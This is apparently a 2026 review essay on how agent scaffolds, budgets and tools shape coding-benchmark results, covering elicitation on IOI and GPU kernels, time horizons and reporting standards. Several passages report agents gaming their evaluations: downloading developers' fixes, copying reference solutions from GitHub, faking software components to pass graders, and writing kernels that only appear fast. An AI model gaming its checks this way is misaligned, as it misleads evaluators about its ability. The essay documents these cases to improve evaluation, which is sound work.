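Tight limits may help explain the ten-point gap between the basic and improved scaffolds in Zhang and colleagues' study, which allowed 50 steps per task and 4,096 output tokens per response. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps, and mini-SWE-agent used an average of 80 with GLM-5.3-Flash and 141 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Those averages are for the hardest tasks, which make up only a small part of the 100 that Zhang and colleagues used. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that the basic scaffold often ran out of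 steps after finding a plausible fix, and that the improved one kept the model from repeating searches. Saving steps in this way helps more when the limit is low. Running the basic scaffold again with 300 steps and longer responses would show how much of the gap remains.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found the same pattern when varying the size of the context window. Both versions of Lewis's scaffold kept a full record of the work, but one also shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a window of 20,480 tokens, that version completely solved 72 of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 43 for the other. With 262,144 tokens, the two scored about the same. Lewis tested the window sizes at different times, so something else may have changed between the tests, but it makes sense that managing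 the context helps less when there is plenty of space.

A faulty connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can produce a larger gap than any of these design choices. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, with two adapters. The bare adapter made the model write its patch as text, and 19.3% of tasks succeeded. Many of these patches failed because of a wrong line number or a missing final line break. The full adapter let the model edit the files and then generated the patch automatically, which raised the score to 71.2%. (Liu and Han quote slightly different figures, 19.1% and 73.4%.)

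### Differences in cost

Scaffolds with similar scores can have very different costs. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per trial than the cheapest. Liu and Han trace the differences to the instructions a scaffold sends, the history it keeps and the number of steps the model takes. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took so many more steps in mini-SWE-agent that it cost slightly more there than in Claude Code.

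Dan and colleagues also found that token use per solved task depends on the pairing of model and scaffold. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every scaffold.

Vats and Golev found a far larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but part of it probably comes from how the scaffolds count tokens. Their figures for Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus work out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, including everything sent to the model. That is implausibly low for an agent that resends its instructions and conversation at each turn. In Liu and Han's runs, even the first call in mini-SWE-agent took about 1,400 tokens. Goose reports only a total, which may leave out most of the text it resends. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as one possible cause but still treat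 the 40-fold gap as reliable.

Arjmandi had to correct an error of the opposite kind. The first version of the study counted some stored text twice and reported that the neutral scaffold cost 2.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8 and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus 4.8 and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. It is still uncertain which scaffold costs more with Opus 4.8, because 58 runs ended without a record of their token use. Depending on what those runs cost, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

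### Agents that downloaded the fix

Liu and Han first ran the DeepSeek and Qwen models with network access, then searched the records for copied fixes. In 312 of 439 trials (71%), the agent downloaded the developers' fix, and in all but two of those it then edited a file. Of the scored trials in which the agent downloaded the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models downloaded the fix in only 4 of 445 trials. Liu and Han discarded all the scores from these runs and started again with the network blocked.

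Looking up fixes online can distort a comparison by more than most of the scaffold effects above. When Dan and colleagues were revising SWE-Bench Pro, a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are almost 16% of the 731 tasks then in the benchmark. If one scaffold offers a web search tool and another doesn't, part of the difference in their scores may come from this kind of copying.

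Blocking the network did not stop every shortcut. Some agents that couldn't download a software component made a fake version, which passed when the grader ran in the agent's own environment. Dan and colleagues now grade each patch on a clean copy of the project, where the fakes failed. In their comparison of scaffolds, they blocked the network but did not use the clean copy.

### Direct output is missing from most grids

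Nearly all of these experiments compare one scaffold with another. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent both let a model open files, run code and read the results. Their similar scores suggest that extra tools add little once a model has a command line, but they don't show how much, if at all, a model's score would drop without one.

Hamdi and colleagues included direct output in their grid of models and settings. The interaction between model and setting was larger than the average effect of the setting, but all 17 tasks came from one specialised field.

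*DAR* (2026) also includes direct prompting, though its tasks involve applying written rules instead of writing code. Three of four Qwen models were most accurate on one set of numerical questions when run with the Claude Code scaffold, but weaker models did not consistently do better with it than with direct prompting. A comparable test for coding would add direct output to a design like Liu and Han's, use problems that fit in one prompt, and repeat the runs in every setting.

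## Olympiad problems, GPU kernels and time horizons: looking for the most a model can do

While the crossed experiments compared models with one another, elicitation means searching for the scaffold that gets the best performance from a single model. Evaluators have tried this with programming contests, code for graphics chips and long software tasks. More elaborate scaffolds raised scores a great deal on the first two but made no measurable difference on the third.

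### Fifty submissions at the programming olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2024 it had six problems, each worth up to 100 points, and contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem. A problem consists of subtasks, such as the same puzzle with small inputs and then with very large ones. A contestant keeps the best result on each subtask $t$ from the whole set $S$ of submitted programs:

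$$\text{score}=\sum_{t}\max_{c\in S}s_t(c)$$

Here $s_t(c)$ is the number of points program $c$ earns on that subtask. Two programs that each solve a different subtask are therefore worth as much as one that solves both. A model can easily write thousands of different programs, so the difficulty is choosing which 50 to submit.

OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training in programming. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains how the scaffold chose its submissions. The scaffold treated each subtask as a separate problem and sampled 10,000 programs for it. The model wrote programs to generate random test inputs and validators to check them, and the scaffold kept 256 inputs per subtask that passed at least 75% of the validators. It grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all 256 inputs into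 clusters, then ranked the clusters with a learned scoring function and penalties for errors, which OpenAI tuned on problems from earlier years. It submitted the best program from the best cluster for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest, and moved on once it had solved a subtask.

After the contest, OpenAI ran an early version of o3, its next reasoning model, on the same six problems without this procedure. A gold medal required about 360 points.

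| Model | Choice of submissions | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | Random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-built procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | Samples with the most computation | 50 | 396 |

The 10,000 programs from o1-ioi contained enough correct work for a gold medal, but the hand-built procedure recovered only 57 of the 206 points that a random choice missed. The model could therefore write better programs than its score of 213 indicates, although nobody could have obtained 362 points from it under the contest's rules.

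OpenAI concludes that training had made the hand-built procedure unnecessary. With the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 clearly outperformed o1-ioi, but both the model and the selection method had changed. o3 still had a scaffold, since OpenAI drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The model could also run code while reasoning, and it often wrote a slow but simple program to check the outputs of the fast one. This check was part of what the o1-ioi scaffold did from outside the model. Applying the old selection procedure to o3's samples would have shown whether it still improved the results.

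Ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, show the effect of each step more clearly. o1-ioi reached 1807 without selection, 2092 when OpenAI rejected programs that failed the public examples, and 2214 with the full procedure. The simplest filter accounted for 285 of the 407 points that the scaffold added. Moving to o3 added another 510 points.

### What later contests add

For a while, OpenAI's results pointed towards simpler scaffolds. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that the company placed sixth against 330 human contestants at IOI 2025 with general-purpose models. Its scaffold only selected programs, using another model and a basic rule. OpenAI's Noam Brown suggested that by 2026 the model alone might outperform any scaffold the team could devise. At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, OpenAI solved all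 12 problems, one more than the best human team. Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the company had "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". But two models wrote solutions and one of them also chose which to submit, a job the scaffold had done at IOI.

Elaborate scaffolds still helped open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) used sampling, clustering and ranking to bring gpt-oss-120b to gold level at IOI 2025, where gold required 438.3 points. With one program per problem, the same model averages about 244 points, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026), by some of the same NVIDIA researchers.

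Ficek and colleagues built a scaffold called GenCorrect that uses the contest's grading as feedback. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the scaffold submits ten that differ as much as possible. It then adds the subtask scores and three of the programs to the prompt for the next round. The table gives IOI 2025 scores for two models that NVIDIA trained for contests.

| Model | One program per problem | 200 independent programs, all submitted | GenCorrect, 50 submissions |
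|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC (30 billion parameters) | 291 | 461 | 468 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC (550 billion parameters) | 304 | 505 | 502 |

GenCorrect scored about as well with 50 submissions as independent sampling did with 200. This matters under contest rules, but it doesn't show that feedback let the models solve problems that sampling could not. GenCorrect also generated up to 1,000 programs per problem, and the study has no result for 1,000 independently sampled programs.

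The larger model gained 158.1 points between the first round and the fifth, and the smaller one gained 107.6. Ficek and colleagues attribute the difference partly to better use of feedback. However, the larger model's final lead of 34 points is smaller than its 44-point lead with 200 independent programs, so a better set of first attempts may be enough to explain its larger gain. Either way, the stronger of the two models did not benefit less from the scaffold.

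At IOI 2026, Ultra-CC scored 535.4 during the contest, above the best human score of 498.27, and became the first AI system to beat the top contestant on an IOI problem set. The team had compressed the model so that it could generate more programs in the time available. Compression made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-program score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, so an evaluation of direct output alone would have favored the uncompressed model.

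The team also enlarged the last round to 1,000 programs and ranked them on generated tests. Five later runs with the standard procedure averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so it is unclear how much the special preparation helped. The result does not refute Brown's prediction, which concerned OpenAI's own models. Testing that prediction would require running one of those models on the same problems with and without an elaborate scaffold.

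### Faster GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on the graphics processors that train and run AI models. In KernelBench, a model receives working code written with PyTorch, a common AI library, and must write a faster version that gives the same outputs. The first published results suggested that models were bad at this. METR tested some of the same models in KernelAgent, an agent built for the purpose, and reported the results in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025).

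KernelAgent keeps eight attempts going at once. When one finishes, the agent picks an earlier attempt or the original code, based partly on speed, and has the model try to improve it. Most models made 300 attempts per task, while o1, which cost eight times as much, made 40. The agent also supplies documentation for two GPU programming languages and checks each kernel by running it.

METR measured the speed-up on each task as the old running time divided by the best new one, counting it as 1 if no attempt was faster. It then took the geometric mean over $n$ tasks:

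$$\bar{s}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(1,\frac{T_i^{\text{old}}}{T_i^{\text{best}}}\right)\right)^{1/n}$$

With two tasks, one four times faster and one unchanged, the average speed-up is 2.

| Setup | Average speed-up | Time for a 100-second job |
|---|---|---|
| Best of seven models in the original runs | 1.05 | 95 seconds |
| KernelAgent, best of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | 1.81 | 55 seconds |
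| KernelAgent, o3-mini alone | 1.81 | 55 seconds |
| KernelAgent, best of all four models | 2.01 | 50 seconds |

METR attributes the rise from 1.05 to 1.81 mainly to scaffolding and better prompts. But the budget also rose, from under $1 per task to as much as $35, and speed-ups were still growing after 200 to 300 attempts. METR did not try 300 independent attempts, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from building on earlier kernels. This uncertainty hardly matters for finding the most the models could do, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to copy KernelAgent's design.

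The KernelBench team had also concentrated on whether the code was correct and had not seriously tried to find a maximum. Its original figure of 1.05 is below what PyTorch's built-in compiler achieves. METR's whole project took about four engineer-weeks, which is little work for such a large change in the apparent ability of existing models. METR also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best kernels, after which the model nearly caught up with o3-mini on a set of new tasks, though there were only 14 of them.

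Choosing the fastest of 300 attempts favours kernels that only appear to be fast. METR therefore removed 45 of its original 250 tasks. In some, every correct output was smaller than the grader's error tolerance of 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed. In others, the answer barely depended on the input, so a model could have stored it. METR also discarded 17 kernels that used a form of parallel execution its timer couldn't measure reliably. Another was implausibly fast, probably because it read the correct answer from memory that the reference program had just used.

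*KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision by the benchmark's creators at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, adds a check based on the hardware's maximum speed. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most 990 trillion per second at the usual precision, so any result faster than 0.138 milliseconds must be false. The revision also enlarged dozens of tasks that ran so briefly that the time needed to launch a kernel could account for most of the measured time. METR's study came before this change, so its speed-ups on the shortest tasks are less reliable. False gains remain a problem elsewhere. In a funding proposal on Manifund, the creator of a separate kernel leaderboard reports having disqualified several impressive results after audits.

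The early 2025 models that METR tested never wrote kernels that matched the best human ones, and they failed to adapt a well-known kernel, FlashAttention 2, to new requirements. METR did not conclude that these models could replace kernel engineers. It thought that its agent's design, including the limits on output length, might partly explain the failures.

### Time horizons in Claude Code and Codex

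METR is better known for its time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR runs the agent on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of this kind:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

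Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ were four hours and $\beta$ were 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works.

METR usually runs models in one of two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop, named after the method. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before every step, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate them. Readers often ask whether Claude Code or Codex would do better, since their makers have put much more work into them. In a February 2026 note for METR, Nikola Jurkovic tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

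Jurkovic compared the horizons with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing results, with some tasks appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates both horizons each time. This shows how much the comparison depends on which tasks and runs happened to be in the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was ahead in about 85%. By the usual 5% standard, one scaffold would need to lead in more than 97.5% of samples, so neither difference is statistically significant.

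Those percentages concern only which scaffold was ahead, and the comparison could have missed a real difference because the horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR (2026) estimates the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729) and that of GPT-5 at 214 minutes (interval 117 to 480). Running both scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, but the result could still look like a tie even if a product lengthened the horizon by a fifth. An average can also hide opposite effects on different kinds of task, as it did for Opus 4.8 in Arjmandi's study.

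Jurkovic looked for reasons the products might have been at a disadvantage. He read runs in which they had done much worse and rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected over spaces or line breaks. He also quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. The products may still have done worse because they were designed for conversations. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though there was no user. GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model trained for that product, might have done better.

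Jurkovic compared each product with either ReAct or Triframe, whichever had done better with the same model in preliminary measurements. That was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. This is the right comparison for elicitation, because the evaluator wants to know whether adding a product to the list of scaffolds would raise the maximum. It is less informative about whether products beat simple loops in general.

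Scaffolds can affect METR's measurements. When METR moved to new evaluation software, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the original tasks, and GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. On the enlarged task set, the old and new software gave very similar horizons for both models. By mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no newer comparison with the products. Such a comparison would be hard to do well for the strongest current models, because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

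### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

The search for a good scaffold may matter less with each new model. The main recent evidence for this comes from Ramp, a financial software company that ran models in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. In a November 2026 blog post about the results, *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, micjm (2026) noted that the best models lost little in the generic scaffold. The post lists the three largest and three smallest losses, along with each model's score on a general intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

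| Model | Intelligence index | Maker's scaffold | Command line only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across 13 models, the index explained 30% of the variation in the losses (p = 0.051). This is weak support, especially since micjm tested the pattern after seeing it in the chart, which makes a low p-value more likely. GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, though their indexes are almost the same. A model's maker may matter as much as its ability, since the two Claude models in the table lost almost nothing and the two GPT models lost the most. Codex may help OpenAI's models more than Claude Code helps Anthropic's,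 as CAIS's results on SWE-bench Pro also suggested.

In October 2026, Naresh Jain published *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), a small experiment that seems to support the same conclusion. Agents built the same web service with and without a "behavioral harness" of formal specifications, worked examples and instructions for checking the result. According to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), which summarises the figures, GPT-6 Sol passed all 178 hidden tests in all ten runs either way, and the harness only raised its cost per attempt from $0.41 to $2.68. With the harness, a cheaper model went from three successful runs out of ten to ten. Because GPT-6 Sol already succeeded every time without the harness, this single task was too easy to show how much a harness might help it on harder work.

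Starace found the opposite pattern on GAIA's harder questions. GAIA tests general assistants on web research and reading files, so it is only indirect evidence about coding. Starace compared a ReAct loop with two more structured scaffolds, one with a planner, an actor and a rater, and another that writes a complete plan before carrying it out. The table gives accuracy on the harder questions, excluding runs in which a fault in Anthropic's service interrupted the agent.

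| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then act | Largest gap | Gap between the last two scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 4.3 |

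Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, shows the largest gap, at 28 points. The gap shrinks to 14 points if the interrupted runs count as failures. Counting them this way penalises the structured scaffolds for a fault in the service, but excluding them could favour those scaffolds if the fault occurred more often on hard questions.

A more serious problem with attributing the 28 points to the scaffold's structure is that the ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. As Starace acknowledges, only the two structured scaffolds had the same tools, so the last column is the fairer comparison. For the Claude models, that gap falls from 26.2 points to 3.5 and then 1.3 as the models get stronger, which Starace had predicted. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a strong model, still gained 11 points from planning first.

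All the models also ran with reasoning switched off. A scaffold that makes a model plan or check its work could add less when the model already does so before it acts. The study shows that a strong model's score can depend heavily on its whole setup, including the tools, but not that current coding models, which usually reason at length, need a planner and a rater.

Ramp and Starace also tested different changes. Ramp took away a product's extra features but left the model a command line, which is often enough for coding. Starace's largest gaps appeared when the tools for finding information changed as well. A strong model may work well without a product's prompts and menus but still need access to the right information. In the contests, where the scaffold mainly supplied extra attempts and a way to choose among them, the larger NVIDIA model gained more than the smaller one. A well-trained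 coding model will therefore probably lose little in a minimal scaffold, but extra computation or better tools may still help it.

### Why a failed search doesn't set an upper limit

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may be due to the setup. Jurkovic found that two products did not measurably raise the time horizons of two models. That result doesn't cover untested scaffolds, and three of the four he compared are built around a single agent acting in a loop. Before METR built KernelAgent, someone could have wrongly concluded from seven models' average speed-up of 1.05 that they had little ability to write fast kernels.

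An agent that solves every task correctly can still improve the speed of its code. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes a different agent with the same name, which had produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks. After its developers gave it hardware measurements, its kernels for the 100 first-level tasks ran on average twice as fast as the earlier version's.

Safety evaluators can't wait for a complete search, because a company has to decide whether to release a model or how well to protect it. Evaluators also have to allow for later work on the model. In an early study from 2024, METR explains that its example evaluation protocol adds a safety margin because the developer may improve the agent before the next evaluation, or someone may steal the model and improve the agent themselves.

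In the study, METR tried to estimate how large such a margin should be. On 195 varied tasks, OpenAI's training had raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30% in a basic scaffold. METR then raised it to 38% with better tools, prompts and selection of actions, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so an evaluator who picks a scaffold carelessly may need a larger margin.

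Suppose an evaluator wants to be sure that an agent cannot complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the best scaffold so far reaches 38%. Adding the eight points from METR's study gives 46%, and the model passes. Adding the 28 points from Starace's gives 66%, and it fails. Neither gain was measured on dangerous tasks, so neither is a sound basis for the decision. The evaluator would need to spend some weeks improving the agent on tasks like the dangerous ones to see how much the score rises. If it is still rising when the money runs out, as the kernel speed-ups were after 300 attempts, the margin added to the score has to cover gains that a better-funded group could make. A score that has stopped rising is more reassuring, but only about the kinds of scaffold the evaluator has tried.

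## Reporting both settings

A search for the most a model can do has no clear stopping point, and few evaluators have the resources to run one for every model they test. One proposal that takes fewer resources is for routine published scores to cover two settings, direct output and at least one fixed, public scaffold. Evaluators would use the same tasks and grader in both settings and report the budget, number of attempts and cost with each score.

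Hamdi and colleagues came close to this with their finite element tasks and listed each setting's token limits, time limits, internet access and submission rules side by side. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a benchmark in which models write software tools, also reports direct output and agent results in one table. All models get the same prompt template and run at temperature zero, and the agent has up to ten steps in which it can run its code.

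### What the two scores mean

The direct score estimates how often a model writes a correct program from the prompt alone. The scaffold score estimates how often it finishes the task with particular tools and a particular budget. If $S_0$ is direct output and $S_1$ is the published scaffold, the difference is:

$$D(M)=B(M,S_1)-B(M,S_0)$$

$D$ depends on the model's skill as an agent and on everything else that changes between the settings. In the finite element study, DeepSeek V4 Flash could write up to 393,216 tokens in a direct response but only 30,000 per call in the scaffolds. It still gained 33 points in SimpleAgent, and might have gained more with a higher limit.

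$D$ also depends on the direct prompt. In *AgentScript-Eval*, 30 tasks required a new program. Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of them in direct output and five as an agent without guidance. With two worked examples in the prompt, it solved three in direct output, which cut the agent's lead from five tasks to two. On the other 70 tasks, the examples lowered the direct score, so over the whole benchmark they widened the agent's lead from eight points to 12. Evaluators should publish the prompt they used, because neither prompt is the correct baseline. They should also count attempts the same way in both settings, which *AgentScript-Eval* does not do.

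A model that already does well has less room to improve. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gained 7.1 points in SimpleAgent, which is six more successes out of 85. Opus 5 had 18 failures in direct output and GPT-5.6 Sol had 27, so the gain cut Opus 5's failures by a third and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 22%.

$D$ can also be negative, as it was for three of the four models that Shibaev and colleagues limited to ten steps, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that a model is weak at programming.

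### What people publish now

AI companies also often publish scores both with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. "With tools" can mean web search, running code or both, usually in the company's own scaffold, so the gains from tools aren't directly comparable between companies' models.

The SWE-bench team runs every model in mini-SWE-agent on its shell-only leaderboard and shows the scaffold's release number beside each entry. The team makes general fixes but doesn't tune the setup to raise scores. It warns that results from releases 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable, because the older releases extracted commands from the model's text while the newer ones use the model's built-in tool calling. Vals AI also uses a minimal scaffold. These leaderboards work well for comparing models as agents, but without a direct-output score they can't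 show how much a model depends on searching and running code.

Terminal-Bench entries name both the agent and the model. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that reports also need to name the benchmark version. They found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, helped to repair them for version 2.1, and ran 19 pairings of agent and model on both versions. The order barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.958), but scores moved by up to 12 points and pairings by up to three places.

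The time limit had a larger effect. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed 32 times as much time, most of that gap closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to five. Codex's advantage was mainly speed, which matters to users but is different from being able to solve more tasks. An entry should therefore give the benchmark version and the time limit as well as the two names.

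Company announcements usually contain less detail. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the results tables from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all released models in the same week of September 2026. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the companies reported 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. These scores don't come from one experiment, so they aren't a proper ranking. Google and Meta took their competitors' scores from a public leaderboard, and several of OpenAI's comparison figures match Anthropic's exactly.

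Some of the tables give different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% and 46.7%. Opus 5 is ahead in both, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's. Matching scores are not always independent confirmation. Anthropic and Google both list 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, but Google copied its figure from Anthropic. Meta lists 68.3%.

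Marie accepts that companies reuse published results, but she objects that a company can tune the setup for its own new model and then compare that model's results with older or lower-effort results for its competitors. Running all the models in one public scaffold would solve this problem, which a direct-output column would not solve on its own.

Research papers often leave out the same details. In *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, Baltes and Treude (2026) reviewed 325 experiments with coding agents from 146 peer-reviewed papers. The papers gave the exact version of every scaffold for only 15 experiments, the dates of the runs for five, and a full record of every run for 31. Baltes and Treude did not check the papers' linked code, which may include some of these details, and AI models did most of the annotation. Still, neither limitation easily explains gaps this large.

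Versions matter because scaffolds change quickly. Baltes and Treude cite a comparison of 35 releases of one scaffold, Qwen Code, all with the same model. Tokens per task rose from about 391,000 to 668,000, but the share of tasks solved did not rise. Reporting a version takes little space. For example, *JobBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, lists Claude Code 2.1.2 and Codex CLI 0.125.0. The table for CORE-Bench v1.1 in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* adds the reasoning setting and an interval for each score. For an agent that solved 38 of 39 tasks, the interval runs from 86.8% to 99.5%, so a lead of one task is weak evidence that one agent is better.

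### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent result come with a Harness Card, a form with seven parts. The last column shows how they filled it in for the most elaborate of their three scaffolds.

| Part | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, file and network access, step and time limits | Docker container; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
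| Tools | Available tools, their descriptions, error messages | Only tools relevant to the task; short descriptions; structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; search returns the five most relevant |
| Scheduling | Loop, retries, stopping rule, delegation | Three attempts with growing delays; can go back three checkpoints |
| Observability | Records kept | Full logs; last ten checkpoints |
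| Verification | Tests and checks on the output | Self-checks; output validation; detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | Mainly a list of permitted tools |

A reader can compare two cards to see where the scaffolds differ, but finding out which difference affected the scores requires an experiment that changes one part at a time. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say that a reader with two cards could tell whether the model, the scaffold or their interaction caused a difference in scores.

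Baltes and Treude point out that the card has no place for the scaffold's version, the date or the cost. It also omits the limit on response length, which probably lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score in OpenCode, and the interface that connects the scaffold to the model. According to Epoch AI, the company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

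To fill other gaps in reporting, *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes a package that includes the exact saved version of the tasks and environment, logs complete enough to replay a run, and intervals instead of single numbers.

### One scaffold or a grid

A card describes a scaffold but doesn't make two scores comparable. Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for making scores comparable. In a locked design, every model runs in the same scaffold, so scaffold differences don't affect the ranking, but the ranking applies only to that scaffold. In a crossed design, the evaluator varies both the model and the scaffold, as in their own grid of three models and three scaffolds.

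The smallest crossed design has two models and two scaffolds. The evaluator keeps the task order, environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules the same, and chooses scaffolds that differ in something likely to matter, such as whether they summarise old steps. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the variance across models and across scaffolds, the ratio of the two, the number of rank reversals, and this measure of the interaction:

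$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{interaction}}}{SS_{\text{interaction}}+SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{interaction}}$ is the variation due to the interaction and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining variation, such as differences between repeated runs. The measure tends to be too high in small grids. With only two models and two scaffolds, the four scores are easier to understand than the measure.

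A grid this small also needs many runs. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its variance is twice that of a single comparison between setups. With $n$ tasks, $k$ runs of each setup and a share $f$ of outcomes that flip when an identical setup runs again, noise alone gives it a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2f}{nk}}$$

With 100 tasks, two runs and a flip rate of 10%, the standard error is 3.2 points, so an interaction smaller than about six points could easily be noise.

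A report of two models in both settings is better treated as two locked designs on the same tasks. Each gives a ranking of the models, and readers can see whether the rankings agree. The report resembles this minimum grid, with direct output as one of the scaffolds, but it doesn't strictly qualify because the stopping rules can't be the same when one setting ends after a single response.

### Comparing scores over time

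Direct output is easier to repeat when new models appear. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues automated FEM-Bench so that anyone can rerun it on a new model, and designed it so that others can add tasks as the old ones become too easy. For the scores to stay comparable, the old prompts must not change, and new tasks should go into a new numbered version with a separate score.

Evaluators should also save every output. If a test turns out to be wrong, they can regrade the saved outputs without calling the models again, even if the provider has withdrawn those models. They can also apply new measures, such as the partial credit that Mohammadzadeh and colleagues plan to add. Regrading an agent's final program works less well, because the agent might have written a different program if a fault in the environment hadn't misled it.

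Freezing the prompts doesn't help if the rest of the test changes. In 12 of the 28 faulty Terminal-Bench tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a public record of changes, and they rerun the reference solutions to find tasks that have broken.

Scaffolds need version numbers for the same reason. Epoch AI keeps a dated log for the scaffold it uses on SWE-bench Verified. The major upgrade of February 2026 became version 2.0.0. Three smaller changes became versions 2.0.1 to 2.0.3, and Epoch AI said it did not expect them to affect existing scores. It also chose tools with public specifications that had lasted through several generations of models, which should make major upgrades less frequent.

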